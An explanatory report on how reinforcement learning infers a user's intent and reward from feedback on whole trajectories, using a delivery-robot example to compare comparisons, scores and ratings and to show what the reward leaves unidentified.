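# Inferring a User's Intent from Feedback on Whole Trajectories, and What That Feedback Leaves Unknown About the Reward

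## What does it mean to infer intent from feedback on whole trajectories?

In reinforcement learning, an agent such as a robot or a game-playing program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number for each step the agent takes, and in the standard setting a designer has already written the rule that produces it. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write that rule. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, give the example of a robot that must fold a pile of clothes. It is unclear what reward would help the robot along the way, but checking at the end whether the clothes are properly folded is fairly easy.

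When designers do choose numbers, the choice can be arbitrary. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, cite a medical treatment study that gave a patient's death a reward of −60. Doctors want to avoid a death no matter what, but an infinitely negative reward breaks the usual algorithms. Designers therefore have to pick a finite value, as Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*.

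People can often judge an agent's behaviour even when they cannot write down the rule it should follow. Trajectory-level feedback is one score, label or comparison for complete runs of the agent's behaviour, with no judgement of single steps. Step-level feedback, also called process supervision, gives a separate reward or judgement for each step. An algorithm that receives only trajectory-level feedback has to infer what the person wanted from judgements of whole runs. Wirth and colleagues describe this task as determining the expert's intention and finding behaviour consistent with it. Intent here means what the user wants from the behaviour, known well enough to choose between behaviours in a given setting, even without a complete reward function.

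### Basic terms

An agent acts in steps. At each step it is in some state, which describes its situation, and it takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, possibly at random, with probabilities called transition probabilities. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run of the agent from start to finish, and a trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in that run. A segment is a stretch of a trajectory that a judge sees on its own.

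A reward function assigns a number to each step, and the sum of those numbers over a trajectory is its return. Later rewards are often discounted, meaning they count for less than earlier ones. The Q-value of an action is the expected return from taking that action in a given state and then following a given policy. The advantage of an action is its Q-value minus the policy's average Q-value in that state.

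In symbols, following Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, an action a in state s leads to a next state s′ and earns the reward R(s, a, s′). With a discount rate γ, the trajectory ξ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂, …) has the return

G(ξ) = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

Write Vπ(s) for the return to expect from state s under the policy π. Then the Q-value and the advantage are

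Qπ(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ Vπ(s′)]

Aπ(s, a) = Qπ(s, a) − Vπ(s)

where E is the average over the possible next states. An optimal policy has the highest expected return, averaged over the starting states. Under it the best action in each state has an advantage of zero and every worse action a negative one.

Chess annotation illustrates the difference between a Q-value and an advantage. Commentators mark moves with symbols from "??" for a blunder to "!!" for an excellent move, and they separately mark positions by which side stands better. Fürnkranz and colleagues observe that a very good move can still leave a poor position, since it may be the only move that saves the player from imminent defeat. Such a move has a low Q-value but a large advantage over what the player would do on average.

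### A delivery robot

This report uses one small example throughout. A delivery robot first chooses a quiet street or a busy one, and then, at the end of the street, chooses the front door or the back door. The user's reward is 2 for a quiet street and 0 for a busy one, and 1 for a front-door delivery and 0 for a back-door one. Nothing is random, and rewards are not discounted.

| Trip | Reward for the street | Reward for the door | Return |
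|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet street, front door | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Quiet street, back door | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Busy street, front door | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Busy street, back door | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot's designers do not see this table. The user judges whole trips and never comments on the street or the door alone.

### The forms the feedback takes

Most work uses pairwise comparisons, in which the user sees two trajectories and picks the better one. If the robot's user prefers the trajectory with the higher return, they will pick the quiet street with the back door over the busy street with the front door. Real interfaces usually allow other answers. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), people could also call two clips equally good or say that they could not compare them, and the system discarded the incomparable pairs. Some researchers also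 ask how strong the preference is. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) describes a scale from "strongly prefer A" to "strongly prefer B" that outperformed plain either-or choices in earlier work.

A numerical score judges one trajectory at a time. In *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020), the score is exactly the sum of the step rewards, so the best delivery trip would score 3. That is an idealisation, and scores on a fixed scale are closer to what a person might give. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) simulates raters who mark behaviour from 1 to 10.

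The coarsest judgement of a single trajectory is a good/bad label. Chatterji and colleagues study a learner whose only feedback is one such label at the end of each episode. In their model, the probability of a "good" label depends on features of the whole trajectory, and they do not assume that it derives from rewards for individual steps. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a binary or numerical verdict on an episode is sometimes called critique.

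Feedback can also be a grade, which falls between a yes-or-no label and a real-valued score. *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lets people sort single trajectories or segments into classes such as "very bad", "bad", "ok", "good" and "very good". *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues, 2025) has the user assign a whole number from 0 up to some maximum when the episode ends. Elahi and colleagues argue that such a grade is easier to give than a real-valued reward and more expressive than a yes or no.

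These forms carry different information. Ratings imply comparisons, since anything rated "good" beats anything rated "bad", but Wirth and colleagues point out that pairwise comparisons alone do not yield ratings. White and colleagues stress that a comparison does not show how much better the preferred trajectory is, or whether it is any good at all. A user who compares the two busy-street trips can prefer the front door but cannot add that both trips were poor.

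It is less clear which form of feedback people find easiest. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because they found that people could compare consistently much more easily than they could give consistent absolute scores, especially in continuous robot control tasks. White and colleagues found that people experienced rating as less demanding, discouraging and frustrating than comparing. These findings don't conflict much, because the first concerns the consistency of numerical scores and the second concerns the effort of choosing among a few named classes. In the study by Kharyal and colleagues, participants reported a low workload, but their ratings still varied substantially from person to person.

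### Why whole runs are easier to judge than steps

People give feedback on whole trajectories partly because modern reinforcement learning can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and no one can score every step. Efroni and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car. A person asked to score each state and action might refuse such a "Sisyphean" task, or take too long for the answers to be useful. In their other example, a multi-stage user interface, users become less patient as they are asked more questions, and their opinion of the interface may worsen, so asking too often can distort the opinion the designer wants to measure.

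Judging a single step is also a harder kind of task than judging a whole trajectory. Wirth and colleagues distinguish between judging an action by its immediate effect and by its long-term outcome. Judgements of immediate effect are hard to add up because each holds for only one state, while judgements of long-term outcome require the expert to foresee the rest of the run. If asked about the turn into the quiet street, the delivery user would have to decide whether to grade the street itself or the trip that follows. A complete trajectory leaves nothing to foresee, which is why Wirth and colleagues call trajectory preferences "arguably the least demanding" type for the expert. Palattuparambil, Karimpanal and Rana (2024), in *Dynamic Policy Fusion for User Alignment Without Re-Interaction*, likewise call feedback on single states and actions unintuitive and mentally taxing.

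Feedback on whole trajectories moves the difficulty from the person to the algorithm, which must work out which states or actions led to the person's judgment. Researchers call this the temporal credit assignment problem. Efroni and colleagues note that one cannot in general recover the rewards for individual steps from their sum.

Length limits how easy trajectories are to judge. *PAWS* (2026), a method for learning from preferences, uses short segments of fixed length on the grounds that people's preferences over long trajectories are hard to elicit reliably. But Christiano and colleagues found that raters needed a while just to understand what was happening in a very short clip, whereas for longer clips evaluation time grew roughly in proportion to length. Longer clips gave the algorithm more information per clip but less per frame. They chose the shortest length at which evaluation time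 had become proportional to length, which was between one and two seconds. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) divide each episode into segments and give the learner feedback at the end of each, so that feedback can range from trajectory-level, with one segment per episode, to step-level, with one segment per step.

### From preference learning to deep networks

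The field grew out of reinforcement learning and preference learning, a part of machine learning that works from comparisons between objects. An early related framework was TAMER, introduced in 2009 by W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, in which a trainer encourages or discourages an agent's actions in specific states. In 2011 and 2012 Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag published methods that learned from a person's preferences between behaviours.

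In 2012, Fürnkranz and colleagues presented a formal framework in which a user can say which trajectory is better for some pairs, and they derived from this an ordering of policies and then of actions. A numerical reward ranks all trajectories from worst to best, but their framework requires only a partial order, in which some pairs have no ranking, as when one treatment is gentler and another more effective. The same year, Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli used comparisons of short trajectories to infer which policy the user had in mind, although a statistical model generated the "human" answers in their experiments.

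These systems were small. According to Christiano and colleagues, Akrour's group worked on continuous problems with four degrees of freedom and on small discrete ones, with rewards built from hand-coded features. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues applied the same basic approach to Atari games and to simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom, using neural networks for both the policy and the reward, and short clips in place of whole trajectories. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. Each answer took three to five seconds on average, and the experiments with human feedback took thirty minutes to five hours of a person's time. On the simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the true reward.

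The same method also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had a reward function, using 900 comparisons in under an hour. The researchers made those comparisons themselves, so the result is little evidence of what an outsider could have taught the robot. Preference-based methods are now best known for training large language models.

### Three targets of inference

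What the inference must produce depends on what the user needs the learned reward for. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, formalize this by defining a separate measure of failure for each use.

The most ambitious target is the full reward function, meaning every number in the delivery table or its equivalent for a real task. Failure here is the distance between the learned reward and the true one. A reward function is attractive because it is compact and can be used to plan in a new environment or predict which of two unfamiliar trajectories the user would prefer.

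A more modest target is a policy that is optimal in one environment. Failure is then measured by how much lower the policy's average return is than that of the best policy there, and this difference can be zero even when the learned reward is wrong. For example, doubling every number in the robot's table doesn't change the best trip, which is still the quiet street and the front door. Skalse and colleagues show more generally that feedback suffices for a purpose if all the reward functions that would have produced that feedback lead to the same result for that purpose. Some methods don't use a reward function. *SP3O* (2026) estimates differences in return from preferences between segments and improves the policy directly from those estimates.

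The least demanding goal is to infer intent well enough to adjust existing behaviour. Palattuparambil and colleagues imagine a navigation system trained to minimise travel time, and a user who would accept a slightly longer trip on quieter roads. The system can already reach the destination, so the user doesn't have to convey from scratch what a good trip is. The researchers' method infers the user's preference from scores on old trajectories and then blends it into the trained policy. In the evidence so far, a program produced these scores by counting how often each trajectory met the preference, so the scores were more regular than a person's would be.

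The more modest targets can be met without meeting the more ambitious ones. A full reward function and the transition probabilities are in principle enough to compute an optimal policy, but knowing that policy does not determine the rewards. Similarly, a delivery company could learn that a customer likes quiet streets, and change the robot's route accordingly, without knowing which trip would be best for that customer overall. However, what is learned from the modest targets is less general. Lazzati and Metelli treat planning in an environment with different dynamics as a use in its own right, and feedback that is enough to choose a route on one street plan may not be enough on another.

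Another reason to keep the targets apart is that a complete step-by-step reward may not exist, however much data one collects. Wirth and colleagues warn that an expert's true criterion may depend on more than the current state and action, and Chatterji and colleagues build their theory to allow for this. Take a user who forgives one wrong turn on a delivery but not two. Unless the robot's state records earlier wrong turns, no single reward value for a wrong turn can be right, because how much the user minds it depends on whether it is the first. An algorithm can still look for a policy that this user would approve of, though the policy may also need to keep track of earlier turns.

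## How is a reward learned from comparisons and scores?

To learn a reward from a user's judgements, a designer first assumes a rule for how those judgements depend on the hidden reward. An algorithm then searches for a reward that makes the user's answers likely, or that brings the predicted scores close to the user's scores. It does this by minimising a loss, a number that grows as the predictions get further from the user's answers. The main methods assume different rules, so they can learn different things from the same user.

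### Comparisons

For comparisons the usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers trajectory ξ₁ to trajectory ξ₂ as

P(ξ₁ ≻ ξ₂) = exp G(ξ₁) / (exp G(ξ₁) + exp G(ξ₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[G(ξ₁) − G(ξ₂)]))

where G is the return. Only the difference between the two returns matters. The delivery user would prefer the best trip, with a return of 3, to the trip with a return of 2 with probability 0.73, and to the worst trip, with a return of 0, with probability 0.95. Between equally good trips the model predicts a coin flip. Christiano and colleagues compare the rule to the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

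They store each comparison as two segments with a label for each. The chosen segment gets 1 and the other gets 0, or both get one half if the person called them equal. The algorithm then minimises the cross-entropy loss

L = −Σ [μ₁ log P(ξ₁ ≻ ξ₂) + μ₂ log P(ξ₂ ≻ ξ₁)]

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the labels and the sum runs over all comparisons. The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to what the person chose. With the correct returns, a user who picks the trip worth 3 over the trip worth 2 adds 0.31 to the loss, and a user who picks the other way adds 1.31. Researchers still use this loss. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) applies it to comparisons of single states, with ties again coded as one half.

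The loss depends on the step rewards only through their sum over each trip, so one comparison raises the reward of every step in the preferred trip by the same amount and lowers the reward of every step in the other. Suppose the user prefers a quiet street followed by the front door to the same street followed by the back door. The street is in both trips, so its changes cancel and only the door rewards change. If the user instead prefers the quiet street with the back door to a busy street with the front door, the update raises the reward of the back door along with that of the quiet street, even though this user likes back doors less. Other comparisons have to correct that error. The algorithm can tell steps apart only because trips share some steps and differ in others.

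The output is a reward function, here a neural network that assigns a number to any step, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on it. Christiano and colleagues needed three adjustments to make this work. First, they penalized large network weights. Without a penalty, if a user always picks the trip with the higher return, training the reward network can keep lowering the loss by scaling up all the rewards, which pushes the predicted probability of each choice towards 1. Second, they assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because raters sometimes make mistakes even when the difference is enormous. This lowers the predicted probability of choosing 3 over 0 from 0.95 to 0.91 and limits how far one mistake can distort the reward. Third, they rescaled the predicted rewards to an average of zero and a fixed spread, because the comparisons don't determine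 the overall level of the rewards.

### Scores

With scores the rule is simpler: the score of a trajectory is the sum of its step rewards, plus noise. Efroni and colleagues turn this into a linear regression. For each trajectory they count how often the agent took each action in each state, and they put the counts in a vector d. If r is the list of unknown step rewards, the expected score is the product d·r. The algorithm picks the r that minimises

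Σ (d·r − score)² + λ‖r‖²

which is the sum of squared errors plus a penalty, with weight λ, on large rewards. The solution has an exact formula, r̂ = (DᵀD + λI)⁻¹Dᵀv, where the rows of D are the count vectors, v lists the scores and I is the identity matrix.

The delivery robot has six state–action pairs to count. At the start it can take the quiet or the busy street, and at the end of each street it can take the front or the back door. Its four possible trips give four equations:

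- quiet street + front door after quiet = 3
- quiet street + back door after quiet = 2
- busy street + front door after busy = 1
- busy street + back door after busy = 0

Four equations cannot determine six unknowns. For example, adding 1 to the reward for the quiet street and subtracting 1 from the reward for both doors that follow it leaves every score unchanged. More trips don't help, because they repeat the same four equations. If the designers build in the assumption that a door is worth the same on either street, four unknowns remain, but the scores still don't determine them. Subtracting a constant from both streets and adding it to both doors would leave every score the same.

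When λ is very small, the penalty makes the regression return the solution with the smallest sum of squared rewards. This gives the quiet street 1.67 and the busy street 0.33, while the user's own values are 2 and 0. These rewards predict every score perfectly, but nothing the user said favours them over the alternatives. They result from the designers' choice to penalise large rewards. The guarantee that Efroni and colleagues prove for their estimator has a similar limit. It measures the error in r with a weighting that depends on the trajectories seen so far, so it can ensure accurate predicted scores for such trajectories without ensuring an accurate reward for each step.

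### Good/bad labels and grades

A label such as "good" is too coarse for this kind of regression, so Chatterji and colleagues use a logistic model. They describe each trajectory by a list of known features φ(ξ) and assume that

P("good") = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·φ(ξ)))

where w is an unknown list of weights. The loss is the cross-entropy between labels and predicted probabilities, plus a penalty on large weights, and the output is an estimate of w. The features may simply record which action the agent took in which state at each step. They may also describe the run as a whole. For the user who forgives one wrong turn but not two, a feature for "two or more wrong turns" would capture what no fixed reward for a single wrong turn could.

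In this model, the agent aims to maximise the probability of a "good" label, which is not quite the same as maximising a sum. Suppose that w·φ for each delivery trip equals its return. The four trips then earn a "good" with probabilities of 0.95, 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50. Choosing the front door adds 1 to the return after either street, but it adds 0.07 to the probability of a "good" after the quiet street and 0.23 after the busy one. Now suppose the front door is risky, and trying it adds 1 to the return with probability 0.6 and subtracts 1 otherwise. An agent that maximises the return should try it after either street, but one that maximises the probability of a "good" should try it only after the busy street, because after the quiet one the expected loss in probability exceeds the expected gain. This is why Chatterji and colleagues warn that the best policy may depend on the agent's history,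 even when the features add up step by step.

Elahi and colleagues extend the model to grades from 0 to K − 1. Each grade i has its own list of weights wᵢ, and

P(grade = i) = exp(wᵢ·φ(ξ)) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·φ(ξ))

The algorithm chooses the weights that make the observed grades most likely. It then uses the expected grade as the trajectory's reward, so a trajectory with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for the grades 0, 1 and 2 has a reward of 1.1. The fitting step treats the grades as separate categories and ignores their order. The order matters only when the algorithm averages the grades. The average assumes that the user values the step from 0 to 1 as much as the step from 1 to 2, even though the user has only labeled trajectories "bad", "ok" or "good".

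White and colleagues build in the order of the classes from the start. They rescale predicted returns to between 0 and 1 and divide that range into consecutive intervals, one for each class. They place the cuts so that each interval holds as many clips as the person put in that class, which allows for strict and lenient raters. The predicted probability of a class is highest when the return falls in the middle of its interval. Kharyal and colleagues object that this pulls the returns of all trajectories in a class towards the same value. A delivery user who calls both quiet-street trips "good" may still prefer one of them, and the loss penalizes a reward that reflects that preference.

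Their own method uses only the order of the classes. It draws one trajectory from each class, ranks them by predicted return, and takes the squared differences between these ranks and the person's ratings as the loss. If the ratings contain no errors and the network can represent the true reward, the rewards that minimise this loss are exactly those that place every higher-rated trajectory above every lower-rated one. These always include the true reward, which the loss of White and colleagues can exclude, but they also include many others. If the delivery user rates the quiet-street trips "good" and the busy-street trips "bad", any reward that ranks both quiet trips above both busy ones will fit, whatever it implies about doors.

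### Dividing a score among steps

One remedy for the temporal credit assignment problem is to spread the final score over the steps and train the agent on the resulting per-step rewards. The regression above is one way to spread the score.

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, use a recurrent neural network, a kind that takes in a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory of earlier items. The method works as follows:

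1. Collect complete trajectories with their final scores.
2. Train the network to predict the final score at every step, from what has happened so far. The loss is the error of these predictions.
3. Give each step a reward equal to the change in the prediction when that step occurs.
4. Add the remaining prediction error as a correction after the last step, so that the rewards sum to the actual score.

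If the prediction jumps when the robot turns into the quiet street, the turn gets the credit. The correction in the last step keeps every trajectory's total score unchanged. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the optimal policies therefore stay the same, even if the network divides the score badly.

A good division still speeds up learning. In the ideal one, the agent never has to expect any further reward, because each step has already received the full change in prospects that it caused. The expected reward for a step is then

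Qπ(sₜ, aₜ) − Qπ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

with both Q-values computed from the final score. These Q-values depend on the policy π that the agent was following, and so do the step rewards. Take a robot that chooses streets and doors by coin flip. Once it turns into the quiet street its expected score is 2.5, so the street earns 2.5, and the front door then earns the remaining 0.5. If the robot instead takes the front door nine times out of ten, the quiet street earns 2.9 and the front door only 0.1, because the network already expected it. The user's scores are the same in both cases.

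The network can also make errors that the user didn't cause. If the final state reveals everything that happened earlier, the network can predict the score from that state alone, and the early actions that caused the score get no credit. Arjona-Medina and colleagues counter this by giving the network the differences between successive states. They also acknowledge that prediction errors can create spurious rewards. They tested RUDDER on delayed rewards from programs, not on human scores. An agent learned faster on average with RUDDER in 32 of 52 Atari games and faster without it in the other 20. The gains were clearest in games where rewards come late. Palattuparambil and colleagues later used RUDDER to infer a user's preference from simulated scores.

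Randomized return decomposition, which Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, goes back to the regression. It assumes that the score is roughly a sum of step rewards, as with distance covered or time spent. Adding up the predicted rewards of a very long trajectory for every update is expensive. The method therefore samples K of the T steps at random, scales up their sum by T/K, and compares the result with the score. On average this loss equals the ordinary squared error plus a penalty on how much the step rewards vary within a trajectory:

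squared error + T² · (variance of the step rewards) · (1/K) · (1 − (K − 1)/(T − 1))

The penalty vanishes when K = T, leaving plain regression. It is strongest when K = 1, where each step gets an equal share of the score, averaged over all the trajectories that contain it. Ren and colleagues regard the penalty as a benefit. They call the original problem ill-posed because there are far fewer scores than steps, and some rewards that fit the scores perfectly give the agent almost no guidance. The penalty was crucial to the method's success in their simulated robot tasks.

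The table applies these methods to the delivery scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0. It assumes that RUDDER's predictions are perfect and, for the equal-shares column, that each trip occurs equally often.

| Step | User's own reward | Regression with a tiny penalty | RUDDER, coin-flip policy | RUDDER, front door 90% of the time | Equal shares (K = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet street | 2 | 1.67 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 1.25 |
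| Busy street | 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| Front door after quiet | 1 | 1.33 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Back door after quiet | 0 | 0.33 | −0.5 | −0.9 | 1 |
| Front door after busy | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Back door after busy | 0 | −0.33 | −0.5 | −0.9 | 0 |

Regression and RUDDER reproduce all four scores exactly. Equal shares keep the trips in the right order but don't match the scores, giving the best trip 2.75 and the worst 0.25. A robot trained on any column would take the quiet street to the front door. But one column implies that the user cares 29 times as much about a quiet street as about the front door, and another implies that the front door matters more. These differences come from the designer's choice of penalty, the robot's habits and the mix of trips in the data, so it would be a mistake to read the columns as descriptions of the user.

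### What scores and comparisons each record

Comparisons don't show how strongly a user prefers one trajectory to another. The Bradley–Terry model estimates this by assuming that people choose less consistently when the difference in reward is small, so the rate of inconsistent choices indicates how large the difference is. This doesn't work for a delivery user who never makes a mistake. Their choices give the order of the four trips and show that the street matters more than the door, but they are consistent with a street bonus of either 2 or 20.

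Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no algorithm can always find the language model a developer would most prefer if it sees only which of two answers to the same request is better. For example, nearly everyone prefers an answer without a spelling error to the same answer with one, and nearly everyone prefers sound medical advice to dangerous advice, so a reward learned from these comparisons treats the two improvements as equally important. Most datasets also contain only one judgement of each pair, so they don't show how often judgements of the same pair differ. The theorem assumes that every comparison is between answers to the same request. Someone who compares whole deliveries can directly weigh the choice of street against the choice of door, so trajectory comparisons do reveal some trade-offs, though not their exact size.

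Whitfill and Slocum also asked five people how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other, and collected more than 25,000 judgements. The labellers reported that this took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain choice. A model trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% lower mean squared error than a model trained on choices alone. This test favours the first model, which was trained on the kind of number it had to predict, but it does show that the stated amounts are more than noise and that the Bradley–Terry model doesn't recover them from choices. Nobody paid real money, so it is less clear how closely the amounts match what people value.

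Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, relate ratings, which record an absolute level, to comparisons by modeling each rating as a comparison between the item and an imaginary item of neutral quality. They learn the position of that neutral point from the data. But once a user has given several trips the highest mark, the ratings don't show which of those trips the user prefers. People also use scales differently. When Kharyal and colleagues let eight participants choose their own number of classes, the participants used anywhere from 4 to 12, and some classes contained only one trajectory.

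Few studies have tested both ratings and comparisons on the same people. White and colleagues had 20 participants spend 30 minutes rating clips of a simulated robot as good or bad and 30 minutes comparing pairs of clips, in random order. Participants gave about 14 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons. For a running robot whose clips looked much alike, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating. With equal time for each kind of feedback, policies trained on ratings did as well as or better than those trained on comparisons. This is decent evidence that quick ratings can compete with comparisons, but the study was small and used only two rating classes. The speed advantage also depends on whether one counts judgments or clips, since 8.7 comparisons a minute cover over 17 clips, more than participants covered when rating.

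Christiano and colleagues ran a different test, in which a program supplied either comparisons or exact scores. On simulated robots, learning from comparisons worked much better, even though exact scores contain strictly more information. They suspect that the size of the rewards varied too much for a regression on the scores to fit well. On Atari games, where they reduced the rewards to little more than their sign, neither consistently worked better. So part of the advantage of comparisons comes from their loss being easier to fit, which has nothing to do with human judgement.

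Comparisons also contain errors. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), expert users contradicted the task's true reward in 12.8% of their pairwise choices. Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random, which would explain only about 5 percentage points of that error rate, since half of random answers are right by chance. An interface that let the experts compare groups of behaviours lowered the error rate to 10.8%. Asking users how strongly they prefer one option is a possible compromise between comparisons and scores, but it takes them a little more effort. Participants in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) found plain comparisons with an "about equal" option slightly but consistently easier than a sliding scale between the two options.

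According to Fageot and colleagues, most published studies favour comparisons, while most applications still collect ratings because they are cheap to collect. They argue for using both. In their simulations with a fixed feedback budget, a mixture did better than either form alone when the ranking of the best items mattered most and the algorithm directed its comparisons at those items. White and colleagues similarly propose using ratings for a fast first pass and comparisons for refinement. For the delivery robot, a few ratings would rule out the busy street, and one comparison would then settle the choice of door. No one has yet shown with human raters that the mixture justifies running two interfaces.

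## What does unlimited feedback still leave unknown about the reward?

More data removes only some of the uncertainty about a reward. The delivery user's scores for the four trips don't determine the six step rewards, no matter how many times the user scores them. A reward function is partially identifiable when several reward functions fit the feedback equally well, even with unlimited data. The feasible set contains all the reward functions that fit, and its size depends on the form of the feedback.

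### Groups of rewards that feedback cannot separate

Skalse and colleagues treat each source of feedback as a function f that maps a reward function R to everything a user with that reward would reveal by answering forever. For scores, f(R) is the return of every trajectory, and for noisy comparisons it is the probability of every choice. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of this feedback can tell R₁ and R₂ apart. The invariance partition of f groups together all reward functions that have the same f(R). An algorithm with unlimited data finds the group containing the user's reward function, but which member it returns depends on something other than the user, such as the penalty in a regression.

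A use of the learned reward is also a function, g. For example, g(R) might be the best policy for R. The use tolerates the ambiguity of the source if

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

so that every member of a group gives the same result. Suppose the delivery user has only ranked the four trips. Every reward that fits the ranking has the same best trip, so a designer who just wants the robot to take that trip can use any of them. A designer who wants to know how many points a quiet street is worth cannot, because the members of the group disagree about that.

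One source is less ambiguous than another if its groups are subdivisions of the other's groups. This puts all sources and uses in a single partial order, called a lattice. Some pairs of sources have no order because each resolves an ambiguity that the other leaves, so combining them narrows the feasible set. It also follows that processing feedback never removes ambiguity. In the Bradley–Terry model, for example, choice probabilities are computed from returns, so comparisons of full trajectories can never reveal more than exact scores of the same trajectories.

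The framework also applies to other kinds of feedback. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) uses the same two steps for users with several objectives. It first describes the rewards that produce the same answers, then works out which guarantees hold despite the ambiguity.

### How reward can move between steps unnoticed

The main reason that full trajectories leave step rewards open is potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, called its potential, with zero for states where the run is over. Then change the reward to

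R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Each step gains the discounted potential of the state it leads to and loses the potential of the state it leaves. Over three steps, the return becomes

G′ = G + [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). What remains is

G′ = G + γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

After n steps, what remains is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). Over a full trajectory the first term goes to zero, either because the run ends in a state with zero potential or because γⁿ approaches zero. The return then changes only by −Φ(s₀), which depends on the starting state but not on the agent's actions.

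If the end of the quiet street in the delivery example has a potential of −5 and every other state has a potential of zero, turning into the quiet street now earns 2 − 5 = −3. The doors at its end earn 1 + 5 = 6 and 0 + 5 = 5. The robot loses 5 when it enters the street and regains it at either door, so the total reward for each route is unchanged.

| Trip | User's own rewards | Rewards after shaping | Return in both cases |
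|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet street, front door | 2 + 1 | −3 + 6 | 3 |
| Quiet street, back door | 2 + 0 | −3 + 5 | 2 |
| Busy street, front door | 0 + 1 | 0 + 1 | 1 |
| Busy street, back door | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 |

The new rewards, read one step at a time, describe someone who dislikes quiet streets but loves reaching any door at the end of one. No score for a complete trip can rule out that description.

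Potential shaping also explains why the methods in the previous section gave such different step rewards for the same scores. The regression's step rewards are the user's own reward shaped by potentials of about −0.33 at the end of the quiet street and 0.33 at the end of the busy one. RUDDER's potential at the end of each street is the robot's expected remaining reward at that point, which was 0.5 for the robot that flipped a coin and 0.9 for the one that usually took the front door.

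### What each form of feedback leaves open

Skalse and colleagues prove what each source leaves undetermined, assuming the user's answers follow the stated rule exactly. The table gives their results, with the delivery robot in the last column. A fragment is any stretch of a trajectory, including a single step or no steps. "Scale" means multiplying every reward by the same positive number.

| Feedback | What stays undetermined | In the delivery example |
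|---|---|---|
| Exact scores of full trajectories | Potential shaping with zero potential at the start; rewards of unreachable steps | How each trip's score divides between street and door |
| Noisy comparisons of full trajectories | Potential shaping with the same potential at every start; rewards of unreachable steps | The same, plus a constant added to every trip |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Rewards of impossible steps | Nothing |
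| Noiseless comparisons of full trajectories | At least potential shaping with the same potential at every start, scale, and rewards of unreachable steps; sometimes more | Everything except the order of the four trips |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | At least scale and rewards of impossible steps; at most any change that keeps the order of the step rewards and keeps zeros at zero, plus rewards of impossible steps | How much the quiet street and the front door are worth, except that both are positive and the street is worth more |
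| Comparisons of lotteries over full trajectories | Potential shaping with the same potential at every start, scale, and rewards of unreachable steps | The same as for noisy comparisons of full trajectories, plus scale |

The rewards of some steps remain unknown because the user never sees those steps. The environment never allows an impossible step, such as driving through a wall. An unreachable step is one that no run from the usual starting point can include. For example, a robot could drive around inside a fenced garden if someone put it there, so a fragment could show those steps, but a full delivery never will.

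Exact scores leave two free numbers in the delivery example, one potential for the end of each street. Noisy comparisons add only one more. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain why in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. The logistic function is invertible, so each choice probability P gives the exact difference between two returns:

G(ξ₁) − G(ξ₂) = log(P / (1 − P))

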